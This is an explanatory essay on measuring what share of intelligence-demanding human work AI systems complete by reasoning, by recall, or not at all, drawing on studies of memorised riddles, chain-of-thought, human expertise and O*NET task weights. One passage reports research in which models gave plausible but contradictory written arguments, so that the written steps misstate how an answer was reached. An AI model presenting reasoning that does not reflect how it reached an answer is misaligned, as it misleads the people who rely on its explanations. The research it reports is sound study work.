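# Estimating how much intelligence-demanding work AI systems do by reasoning and how much by recall

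## What is being estimated

Answering a customer's tax question is ordinary office work that takes intelligence. Suppose a self-employed customer asks an accounting firm how much of the price of a new laptop she can deduct if she also uses it at home. A clerk who hears this question every week may remember the answer, while one who has never heard it can read the rule, ask how much of the use is for business, and calculate the deduction. Many clerks would do some of both, remembering the rule and applying it to her figures. An AI system could reach the same correct answer in any of these ways, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

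In this estimate, reasoning means working out an answer from the details of the task, through steps that would change if those details changed. Recall means reaching an answer by retrieving stored knowledge, whether a fact, a finished solution or a familiar procedure. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, and applying a well-practised procedure to new numbers can count as either.

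It can be hard to establish whether even people doing very small tasks are using recall or reasoning. Most psychologists hold that adults retrieve a sum like 3 + 2 from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that when both numbers are between 1 and 4, adults may instead count, so fast that they are unaware of it. Part of their evidence is that when one of the two numbers is 1, solution times rise by about 28 milliseconds per step in size among the very small sums, but by only 7 among somewhat larger ones. Defenders of the retrieval view interpret the same data differently. This dispute over such small sums suggests that it won't be easy to establish how an AI system prepares a tax return.

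### The three shares

The estimate starts from a task set, meaning a list of tasks for which people use intelligence. Each task gets a weight, for example the hours people spend on it or the wages they earn for it. R is then the share of the total weight that AI completes by reasoning, M the share it completes by recall, and N the share it does not complete, so that

$$R + M + N = 1.$$

To compute the shares, let $w_i$ be the weight of task $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let $s_i$ be the AI's success rate on the task, the fraction of attempts that meet a stated standard of quality. Let $a_i$ be the fraction of that success which comes from reasoning. Then

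$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i a_i, \qquad M = \sum_i w_i s_i (1 - a_i), \qquad N = \sum_i w_i (1 - s_i).$$

In an invented example, an accounting office spends 60% of its hours on routine questions and 40% on unusual cases. An AI system succeeds on 90% of the routine questions, with a fifth of that success due to reasoning, and on 50% of the unusual cases, with four fifths due to reasoning. R, the share of all the work done by reasoning, is then about 0.27. M, the share done by recall, is 0.47, and N, the share not completed, is 0.26. Reasoning therefore accounts for roughly 36% of the work the system completes. If unusual cases took up 60% of the hours instead, that figure would rise to 47%, even though the system's abilities were the same.

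$a_i$ is the hard number to get. Finding it is the problem of attribution, which means deciding whether a success came from reasoning, recall or both. When both contributed, as with the clerk who remembers the rule and applies it, the split depends partly on a convention for dividing the credit.

### How language models store knowledge, and what written steps add

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, programs that generate text piece by piece by predicting which piece is likely to come next. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust their parameters, the numbers that determine their output, to improve their predictions. Stored knowledge is whatever the parameters hold after training. It does not include documents that a user pastes in or web pages that the system looks up during a task.

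How well a model does a task depends a good deal on how often similar material appears in its training text. *Do AIs reason or recite?* (Varoquaux, 2024) describes a model that calculates (9/5)x + 32 well and (7/5)x + 31 badly. The two formulas are equally hard as arithmetic, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is all over the internet. Models have improved greatly since then, but the example still shows that success at what looks like calculation can depend partly on familiarity.

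A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pass through the network has a fixed depth, which limits how many steps it can carry out when each depends on the last. By writing down a partial result and reading it back in, the model can continue for as many steps as the problem needs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, in a single attempt.

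Some of what written steps add is better recall, so R is not simply the work that AI systems complete with the steps switched on. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with a switch for written reasoning on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which involve no chain of inference. Switching reasoning on improved the results for every model on both sets. Replacing the written steps of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the repeated phrase "Let me think." still raised accuracy compared with no steps, from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The content of real steps helped further, mainly because a model that first writes down related facts is more likely to retrieve the right one.

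A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show whether it reached an answer by reasoning or by recall. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports a test that asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on. Such outright contradictions are therefore rare in reasoning models, but the written steps are still an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

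### What a task demands of people and which route the AI takes

R and M depend on whether the AI reasons or recalls when it does a task. People often infer this from whether the task makes a person reason. But if the AI has stored the solution, the task adds to M and not to R, even if every human has to think hard to solve it.

Some questions require both people and AI systems to recall the answer. Nwadike and colleagues quote an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question, so a person or a model must already have learned it. An open problem in mathematics, by contrast, requires both to reason. They can draw on known techniques, but there is no finished solution to retrieve.

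A person and an AI system can also do the same task by different routes. An account manager who has dealt with one client for ten years can recall when that client's invoices fall due. An AI system that never saw the contract in training, but is given the text, has to reason by finding the payment clause and counting the days, even though anyone in the office would call the task trivial.

The reverse case, where people reason and the AI recalls, causes most of the difficulty in making the estimate. Riddles are a good example. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected thirty riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to puzzle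 out. A hundred adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. Nine language models showed the opposite pattern, getting 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions right.

Memory explains at least part of this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word, and some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This doesn't mean that all of the 84.9% was recall, and the study ran every model with its extended reasoning mode off, so the figures do not apply to reasoning models. Still, the results show that a high score on problems that make people think is weak evidence that the AI reasoned.

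How much reasoning a task demands of humans also depends on who is doing it. *Thinking fast or slow?*, a brain-imaging study of neurologists, sets out the usual account of medical diagnosis, in which experienced physicians recognise common diseases from typical symptoms and turn to analysis only when a case is ambiguous. *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning* notes that novices have fewer past cases to draw on and spend more time on analysis. Diagnosing the same patient can therefore be a reasoning task for a student and a recall task for a consultant, so any rating of how much reasoning a task demands has to specify the kind of worker.

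### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists call the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence, and they call accumulated knowledge and skill crystallized intelligence. Raymond Cattell introduced the terms in 1943, though *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) shows from the two men's letters that Cattell had adopted and renamed an idea of Donald Hebb's. In Cattell's account, crystallized ability consists of habits that a person first formed using fluid ability and can now use without insight. The consultant in the last example went through roughly this change. Cattell also held that intelligence tests measure the combined result of both abilities at every age, so the attribution problem dates back to at least 1943.

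A puzzle from Cattell's student John Horn can be solved with either crystallized or fluid intelligence. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who knows school algebra can call the number of one-legged patients $x$ and write $x + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - x)\cdot 2 = 100$. A child who doesn't know algebra may notice that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and the other half wear none, they average one shoe each, just like the one-legged patients, so there must be 100 shoes. Horn counted the algebra as crystallized and the child's argument as fluid.

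Fluid intelligence corresponds roughly to reasoning and crystallized intelligence to recall, but the fit is loose for AI systems. A person's crystallized skills come largely from their own earlier thinking, whereas a language model acquires much of its knowledge from text that records other people's thinking, so it can hold the solution to a riddle without ever having solved one. The essay *Knowledge reasoning and superintelligence* proposes a measurable version for AI, in which crystallized intelligence is the performance a system reaches with very little computation when answering, and fluid intelligence is whatever it gains from thinking longer. Given what Gekhman and colleagues found, however, part of that gain is improved retrieval, so fluid intelligence in this sense would overstate R. Some writers suspect that today's models are mostly crystallized intelligence, a possibility that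 *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* explores.

### Why R is neither a benchmark score nor a forecast of automation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. The usual score is accuracy. Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers report accuracy even on benchmarks whose descriptions include the word "reasoning", although accuracy doesn't show how a model reached its answers. They ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen only three school-style maths problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may well have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to fill in a familiar pattern, but both get the same mark for a correct answer.

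Benchmark questions also are not weighted by how much time people spend on each kind of work. A model could answer every question on a mathematics benchmark by reasoning and still have a low R if most of the hours in the task set go to letters, schedules and customer queries that it handles from memory or cannot handle.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two abilities. It scores AI systems on ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, with a maximum of 10 points for each. GPT-4, from 2023, got 8 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, which the paper defines as solving novel problems without relying exclusively on learned habits and schemas. GPT-5, from 2025, got 9 for knowledge and 7 for reasoning. These scores measure what a system can do when a test calls for one ability, but a system that can reason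 may still complete most of its everyday tasks by recall. The ten abilities also count equally, however much human work depends on each, and the paper states that its measure does not directly predict automation.

R does not predict how much work will be automated either. An employer who hands routine tax questions to an AI system has automated that work whether the system recalls the answers or works them out, so a lot of work can be automated even when R is small. But an AI system may complete a task by reasoning in a test while firms keep people on the job because of cost, legal liability or customers' preferences. A forecast also concerns a future date, whereas R, M and N describe particular AI systems as they are.

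No published study appears to measure R, M and N together over a weighted set of human tasks. Existing studies address parts of the problem, often in one narrow domain. *Trapped in the past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses chess to separate recall from reasoning by comparing positions close to a model's training data with positions far from it. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling the network components associated with recall cut accuracy on factual questions and left reasoning intact, while disabling those associated with reasoning did the reverse. This suggests that the two routes may be physically distinct, but the experiment used only 60 questions, half of them linguistic puzzles and half factual queries. Neither paper's result can be converted into a share of human work, because chess positions and linguistic puzzles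 have no associated hours or wages.

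## Deciding what counts as reasoning and what counts as recall

To estimate $a_i$, the fraction of success on a task that comes from reasoning, a researcher needs a definition that separates reasoning from recall. Three are in use. Under the source definition, a model recalled an answer if the answer was in its training data. Under the process definition, it reasoned if intermediate steps produced the answer. Under the generalisation definition, it reasoned if it would still succeed on a changed version of the task. Each definition requires a different experiment, and the experiments give different results on a lot of ordinary work.

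### Source, process and generalisation

The source definition is the easiest to state but the hardest for outsiders to apply. The obvious way to apply it is to search the training text for the answer, but outsiders rarely have access to that text for the leading models. Even people with full access have to decide what counts as a match. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the model has seen the question itself or a near copy and can repeat the answer. In task contamination, it has seen many questions of the same type and can fill in a pattern. A search for the exact answer would catch only test-data contamination.

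A statistical technique called influence functions can estimate how much each training document contributed to a given output. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, points out that people with access to a model's internals can use it to trace an answer back to its sources. But the credit may be divided among many sources. In Shalizi's own example, a chatbot writing a job application draws on hundreds or thousands of earlier application letters. None of them contains the whole letter, and it isn't obvious whether it should count as recall under the source definition.

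Nwadike and colleagues give the most precise version of the process definition. They treat reasoning as a search through intermediate states, in which the result so far determines both what to do next and when to stop. One of their examples is a logic question that asks which of four statements exposes the flaw in an argument. In the argument, a report finds that a special programme improved young children's chances at school, and somebody concludes that every child should have it. The correct answer is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education. To find it, a reader has to work out how each statement affects the argument's conclusion.

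One way to test whether a model relies on its written steps is to change one of them and let the model continue. If the step mattered, the final answer should change in a predictable way. If the answer stays the same, the written steps are weak evidence of how the model reached it. A model can pass this test and still reason badly, because its answer can depend on a wrong step.

Nwadike and colleagues also describe two ways of getting a right answer without reasoning. Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen, and it usually survives only small changes in wording. Comprehension covers learned associations that survive rewording but involve no chain of steps. For example, a model asked where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", with options including a desert, a roadblock and "populated areas", can choose correctly because it has learned to associate "people"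 with "populated". In a two-way split between reasoning and recall, comprehension belongs with recall because the association is stored. Comprehension is probably a large category, and an estimate that counted only word-for-word copying as recall would miss it.

Under the generalisation definition, a tester has to decide how much to change a problem. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues that people use the word "reasoning" for two different abilities. The first is applying a memorised template. Most people memorised a method at school for solving equations of the form $ax + b = c$, and Chollet considers using it on $3x + 5 = 2$ to be retrieval of a template instead of an answer. The second is putting together a new method from parts one already has, which someone who knew arithmetic but had never seen an equation solved would need to do to find $x$. Changing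 the numbers in an equation doesn't separate the two abilities, because the template works for any numbers. The tester has to change the problem so that no familiar method fits, which Chollet's puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI tries to do.

Chollet also concluded that language models on their own can only retrieve templates, or at best move between neighbouring ones, and that to do more they would need to be part of a larger search process. This is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model solving an open mathematical problem in a single attempt in May 2026. The model no doubt used known techniques, but combining existing parts into a new method is what Chollet means by the second kind of reasoning. His distinction is still useful, though his conclusion about language models has not held up.

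Even for simple networks, judging by generalisation and judging by process can give different answers. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and only much later starts to get unseen examples right. This passes a generalisation test, but Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as comprehension rather than reasoning, because the network doesn't go through an adaptive series of steps.

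### One multiplication and one contract

Suppose an AI system has to multiply 4,738 by 6,294. It writes out the partial products 18,952, 426,420, 947,600 and 28,428,000, adds them, and gets 29,820,972.

This product is very unlikely to be in the training text, so under the source definition the system reasoned. But the schoolbook method is on thousands of web pages, so if that definition covers methods as well as answers, the system recalled. In the process test, an experimenter changes the result of one step from 18,952 to 18,962 and lets the system finish. If the total comes out 10 higher, it depends on that step, and the work counts as reasoning. A strict reader of Nwadike and colleagues might still object that long multiplication isn't a search, since the order of the operations is fixed in advance. Finally, suppose the system can multiply any new pair of four-digit numbers but fails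 in base twelve. It then passes the mild version of the generalisation test but fails Chollet's.

A routine contract review gives a different pattern. Suppose the system reads a new supplier contract and concludes that it has no cap on liability. The system explains its conclusion, but altering the explanation doesn't change the conclusion. It also spots the missing cap in contracts with unusual wording, but overlooks a risk that isn't on any standard checklist. The table gives the verdicts for both tasks, based on invented outcomes.

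| Test | Long multiplication | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Source: was this answer in the training text? | No: reasoning | No: reasoning |
| Source: was the method in the training text? | Yes: recall | Yes: recall |
| Process: does altering a step alter the answer? | Yes: reasoning | No: recall |
| Generalisation: does it succeed with new details? | Yes: reasoning | Yes: reasoning |
| Generalisation: does it succeed when no familiar method fits? | No: recall | No: recall |

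These differences can largely determine the final figure, even when the system does exactly the same work. In the earlier example, an AI system completed 74% of an accounting office's work. Suppose it answered every routine question by applying a known procedure to new figures. R is then 0.16, or about 22% of the completed work, if known procedures count as recall, and 0.70, or about 95%, if they count as reasoning.

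Working through a familiar procedure can reasonably be counted as either recall or reasoning, because the procedure comes from memory but some of the steps change with the particulars. The sensible course is to record two values of $a_i$ for such tasks, a low one that treats familiar procedures as recall and a high one that treats them as reasoning, and to carry both through to the final estimate.

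### When written steps help a model remember

The process definition can misclassify even answers to simple factual questions, such as the name of a king, which nobody derives. Gekhman and colleagues at Google showed this by switching written reasoning on and off, which left each model's stored knowledge unchanged. To find out which answers a model could reach at all, they drew up to 100 answers per question in each mode and checked whether at least one was right. The models could reach more right answers with reasoning on, and the gap often widened as the number of attempts grew. In some comparisons, the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled. So the written steps brought up answers that the same model hardly ever produced without them, rather than only making already likely answers come up more reliably.

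Hidden inference doesn't seem to explain this. In one of the two question sets, about 90% of the questions involved a single fact, and the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained no more than the others. The researchers had expected them to gain more, but there were few such questions, so the comparison is imprecise.

They found two mechanisms. One, which they call a computational buffer, is that producing more text gives the network more passes in which to compute, whatever the text says. This is why repeating the filler phrase "Let me think." raised accuracy. Writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it to the length of the original reasoning, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra computation and not just from being in reasoning mode. On one question set, though, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or piece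 of a word) and then got worse.

The other mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, is that writing down related facts helps the model answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. The researchers report that short lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning across their questions.

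Under the simple process test, this would count as reasoning, because the list of kings changed the answer. Errors in the steps mattered too. When the researchers checked the facts in each piece of written reasoning, 41.4% of the error-free ones led to a correct answer on one question set, compared with 26.4% of those containing at least one false fact. On the other set the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Yet the name of the tenth king does not follow from the names of the first nine. A better process test would therefore also require that someone who didn't know the answer could get it from the steps, as they could from the partial products of a multiplication.

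This is also why the gain from written reasoning can overstate R. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured that gain on trivia questions and competition mathematics. Olmo-3-7B-Think improved from 41.4% to 55.1% on the trivia and from 71.6% to 85.8% on the mathematics. The two gains are almost equal, although most people would put the tasks at opposite ends of the scale from recall to reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B gained 15 percentage points on the trivia and 55 on the mathematics, so the pattern varies by model, but neither model's gain on trivia was negligible.

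A model may also be unable to retrieve a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and retrieval separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing item. They turned off written reasoning for this test so that the model couldn't infer the answer in several steps. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the passage, using two wordings in each of two directions (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and, in the other direction, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). A model counted as knowing the fact only if it was right more than half the time on all four.

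The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to retrieve 26–34% of them without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. The gap between storage and retrieval was clearest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited ones, but it could directly retrieve only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

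*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that in models trained to reason, written steps recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, compared with only 5–15% of the facts it had not stored, according to a summary Google published in August 2026. This suggests that the steps mostly helped the models remember, although a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The unstored facts that were recovered are the study's closest evidence of reasoning, but the researchers note that some may be lucky guesses or facts that their storage test missed. All the facts came from Wikipedia and needed only one step, so the percentages don't apply to office work.

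The estimate can use the study's test of whether a model recalled an answer or reasoned its way to it. The test doesn't require access to the training data. The study also makes an answer's presence in the training text weaker evidence that the model recalled it, because a model can store an answer, fail to retrieve it, and work it out instead.

### Human expertise as recall

If much of what skilled people do is also recall, a low R for AI systems would distinguish their work from human work less than it seems to. Psychologists have studied this most closely in chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions from real games to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When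 the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master had no advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters store familiar groups of pieces and see at a glance what they once had to reason out slowly.

The master had stored patterns that recur across many games, rather than simply remembering particular games. In a further set of nine positions, the master recognised four, but rebuilt them hardly any better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%). This makes the stored patterns more like Chollet's templates than like memorised answers. One master is weak evidence for a theory, but a later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, supported the main idea and found that masters use even larger groups of pieces than the 1973 study had suggested. Masters also calculate. In Chase and Simon's account, familiar patterns bring promising moves to mind and the player then looks ahead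 to see where they lead, so a single good move can involve both recall and reasoning.

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explains how practice shifts people from working out answers to remembering them. A beginner has only a general method, such as adding by counting on one's fingers. Each time the beginner solves a problem, memory stores a separate record of the problem and its solution. When the problem recurs, the person can either retrieve a stored solution or use the method, and as records accumulate, retrieval is increasingly likely to produce the answer first. Eventually the person may stop using the method but can still return to it, as when an adult adds by counting. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe several lines of evidence for this shift from rules to remembered examples. One of the strongest is that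 people are faster on the exact problems they have already practised.

Others argue that this extends well beyond chess and arithmetic. David Manheim, who writes about the risks of AI, suggests that disputes over whether language models "really" reason also involve an unstated dispute about whether people do. If people seldom reason in the demanding sense, Manheim isn't sure that an AI system would need to do so to match them. After eighteen years of marking student essays, the economist Robin Hanson came to think that the median student mostly learns which words go together. Hanson says most students get the answer wrong when an exam question is written so that those associations mislead them. This is one teacher's impression, but it describes comprehension as Nwadike and colleagues use the term.

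Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, argues that much of culture is formulaic and that this is fine. Epic poets worked from stock phrases, and scientific papers in any one field follow nearly the same plan. Formulas save effort for both writers and readers. For example, a chemist who wants to know which reagents somebody used can go straight to the right paragraph. Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a society has stored in shared forms. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. On this view, language models give their users access to intellect.

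This is more persuasive about form than about content. A biologist may write up an experiment in a standard way after months of working out why the first three versions failed. Counting the paper as recall because its sections come in the usual order would miss most of that work. Shalizi also denies that language models reason at all, a claim that has the same difficulty with recent mathematics as Chollet's. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a repost of Shalizi's slides with comments, the economist Brad DeLong adds that choosing which earlier thinker or model to follow is often the hardest part of a problem. If so, some of what looks like retrieving a template depends on judging which template fits, and that may itself involve reasoning.

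These arguments don't change R for an AI system, but they affect how to interpret it. An R of 0.3 would be close to the human figure if skilled people completed a third of the same tasks by reasoning, but far below it if they completed nine tenths that way. Nobody seems to have measured the human figure.

### The objection that it is all a matter of degree

A sceptic could argue that no line separates reasoning from recall, because any new method uses old parts and any stored solution needs some adapting to fit the case at hand. Ma and Hewitt ran into this problem when they rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but when they read the trained model's output, they found that it often hadn't reasoned in more depth and had just stated the right answer sooner. They came to see better reasoning and a better sense of when an answer is already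 right as lying on a spectrum.

This is a good objection to sorting every success into one of two categories, but a weaker one to estimating $a_i$, which is already a fraction. Logan reports an experiment that measured such a gradual change. Adults checked sums with letters, such as A + 2 = C. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each extra step took them 400 to 500 milliseconds. They then practised each of 80 problems 72 times over twelve sessions. By the end, the extra time per step was close to zero, as one would expect if they were remembering the answers. When the experimenters switched to letters from the other half of the alphabet, the extra time rose again to about 400 milliseconds per step. The time per step therefore indicates how much people are still counting.

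In later, similar experiments, Rickard found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to a problem. Response times followed the usual learning curve within each strategy but not in the combined data. This counts against the details of Logan's theory and suggests that people may switch from one strategy to the other instead of blending them. If so, an $a_i$ of 0.5 could mean that half the successes came from each strategy.

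The harder problem for AI is that there may be more than one continuum between recall and reasoning. Tasks can differ in how close they are to the training text, how much the answer depends on the written steps, and how much success falls when the task changes. These measures agreed in the alphabet experiment, where the experimenters knew exactly what people had practised, the timing revealed the counting, and the new letters tested whether the skill carried over. Outsiders seldom know what a leading AI model was trained on, and the Nepal example shows that dependence on written steps can suggest the wrong conclusion. A continuum can still be measured, but anyone who reports $a_i$ has to say which one they measured.

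### Answers looked up with a tool

Many AI systems can search the web or open files while they work. An answer found this way doesn't come from the model's parameters, so it isn't recall in the sense used here, and merely copying it isn't reasoning either. Researchers who study stored knowledge exclude such lookups. Calderon and colleagues define factual knowledge as the ability to answer without external tools, and Gekhman and colleagues turned search off, although their models often wrote out plans to search anyway.

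Nwadike and colleagues give web search and file lookup as examples of search in their formal sense, since each result affects the next query and the system stops when it has found what it needs. That is a reasonable description of how the system looks for a fact. Choosing the queries, noticing that a page is out of date and reconciling two sources that disagree can all be reasoning, but the fact the system finds is still something another person wrote down.

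The clearest solution is to give lookup its own share, L. If $l_i$ is the fraction of success on task $i$ that comes from finding a ready-made answer during the task, then

$$L = \sum_i w_i s_i l_i, \qquad M = \sum_i w_i s_i (1 - a_i - l_i), \qquad R + M + L + N = 1.$$

R and N keep their earlier formulas. If a system copies this year's mileage rate from a tax authority's website, the success counts toward L. If it then uses the rate to calculate a driver's deduction, part of the success counts toward R. The same applies to documents a user supplies. In the earlier example of the client's invoices, finding the payment clause is lookup and counting the days is reasoning. A calculator differs because it produces an answer that nobody had stored. For calculators, the simplest convention is to judge only what the model did, such as deciding what to calculate and writing the formula.

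Lookup is the easiest route to detect, because the system's log lists each search it ran and each page it opened. Studies also need to record it because switching web search on can move a task from M to L without any change in the model. Otherwise, two studies of the same system could report different amounts of recall just because one of them allowed it to search.

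## Choosing the tasks to count and rating how much thought they need

The formulas for R, M and N add up results over a set of tasks, so somebody has to list those tasks and decide how much each one counts. The list could cover only paid work, all the thinking people do (including in study and private life), or only the tasks people already give to AI systems. The same AI system could get a different R from each list.

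### Paid work and what its task lists miss

Paid work is the best documented of these. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, describes over 900 occupations through roughly 20,000 short task statements, such as "Write applications for research grants." Workers report in surveys which of the tasks their job includes and how often they do them. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data, so using O*NET will make an estimate of R easier to compare with earlier research.

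Some of O*NET's task descriptions are badly out of date. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, point out that O*NET still lists loading film and developing it with chemicals as tasks for photographers, and pasting up layouts by hand as a task for graphic designers. Neither list mentions AI image generators. Outdated tasks therefore get too much weight, and newer work, such as correcting an AI system's draft, may get none.

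Many entries also combine activities that need different amounts of thought. "Diagnose and repair heating systems", for example, includes both finding the fault and replacing the part. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) say in *Where can AI be used?* that this often makes it hard to determine which part of a task is relevant in a given situation. To solve this, they broke the O*NET tasks down into 15,989 smaller activities, such as "Select method".

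A task list can also miss the thinking people do between tasks. Putka and colleagues note that most studies of AI at work look only at tasks, while psychologists who study job performance also count other behaviour that an organisation depends on. They add that a job may not be just the sum of its parts. An office manager who decides which of six problems to deal with first is reasoning, but that decision may not be on any task list. Leaving such decisions out probably makes work look less demanding than it is, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

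New or specialised work causes a similar problem. The research group Epoch AI found O*NET-style lists too coarse for tracking the automation of AI research, and its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* offers a replacement with over sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to report missing tasks. If specialists can't be sure they have listed all the tasks in their own field, a national database covering 900 occupations has surely missed many more.

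### Study, private life and requests to AI systems

Counting only paid work leaves out a student struggling with a geometry proof and a couple working out whether they can afford a house. A list of tasks covering all human thinking would include both, but no such list seems to exist, let alone one that weights the tasks. Time-use surveys don't solve the problem, because they record how long people spend on an activity such as cooking, not how much of that time they spend thinking about it.

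The closest available figures come from records of what people ask AI systems to do. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. That leaves about 46% for work in both months, so a task set limited to paid work would exclude more than half of these conversations. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays and says new sign-ups brought in more casual users. An R calculated with these weights could therefore change between two months partly because of school holidays.

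Records of use have the advantage of containing actual requests with all their details, instead of one-line descriptions. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude rate anonymised conversations for task complexity and for whether Claude had succeeded. But people choose which tasks to bring to an AI system, and someone who expects it to fail at a task may never ask. A task set made of requests will therefore tend to make N, the share not completed, too small.

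Requests also cluster in a few kinds of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding makes up 35% of use, and that the ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Cai and colleagues classified 13,275 AI applications by the activity each one helps with, and found that about 92% of them fell within 6.8% of the activities. Both findings suggest that requests to AI are a poor sample of the mental work people do, although the second counts applications rather than use. Counting conversations also gives a two-minute question the same weight as a week's programming.

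Paid work is the most defensible choice for the main estimate because it includes tasks AI systems can't do, and data on employment and pay are available for it. A second estimate based on actual requests to AI systems would also be useful if it is kept separate from the first.

### How the weights change the answer

Even with the task list settled, R depends on whether a task counts by the time people spend on it or by what employers pay for it. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, have worked out both sets of weights for a large part of the US economy. They started from O*NET's survey answers on how often workers do each task and converted these to yearly counts, from 1 for the rarest tasks through 260 for daily ones to 2,080 for tasks done hourly or more. Let $f_r$ be the yearly count for frequency category $r$, and $p_{kr}$ the share of workers in an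 occupation who put task $k$ in that category. The task's share of the occupation's labour is then

$$\pi_k = \frac{\sum_r f_r\, p_{kr}}{\sum_j \sum_r f_r\, p_{jr}},$$

where $j$ runs over all the tasks in the occupation.

On average, an occupation's top three tasks take about 31% of its labour and the top five take 46%. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so if each took an equal share of the labour, any three would take about 16%. An AI system's results on a few core tasks can therefore largely determine R for an occupation, and a study that counts every task equally will give too much weight to the minor ones.

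Bouquet and Sheffi then combined these shares with employment and pay. Tasks that software built on language models could speed up by at least half make up about 42% of employment but 52% of the wage bill. Tasks that language models can't speed up this much make up 43% of employment but only 34% of the wage bill, because much of that work is manual and poorly paid. These figures estimate possible time savings and don't show that AI completes any of the tasks. If an AI system did complete all the software-exposed tasks and nothing else, N would be 58% by employment and 48% by wages.

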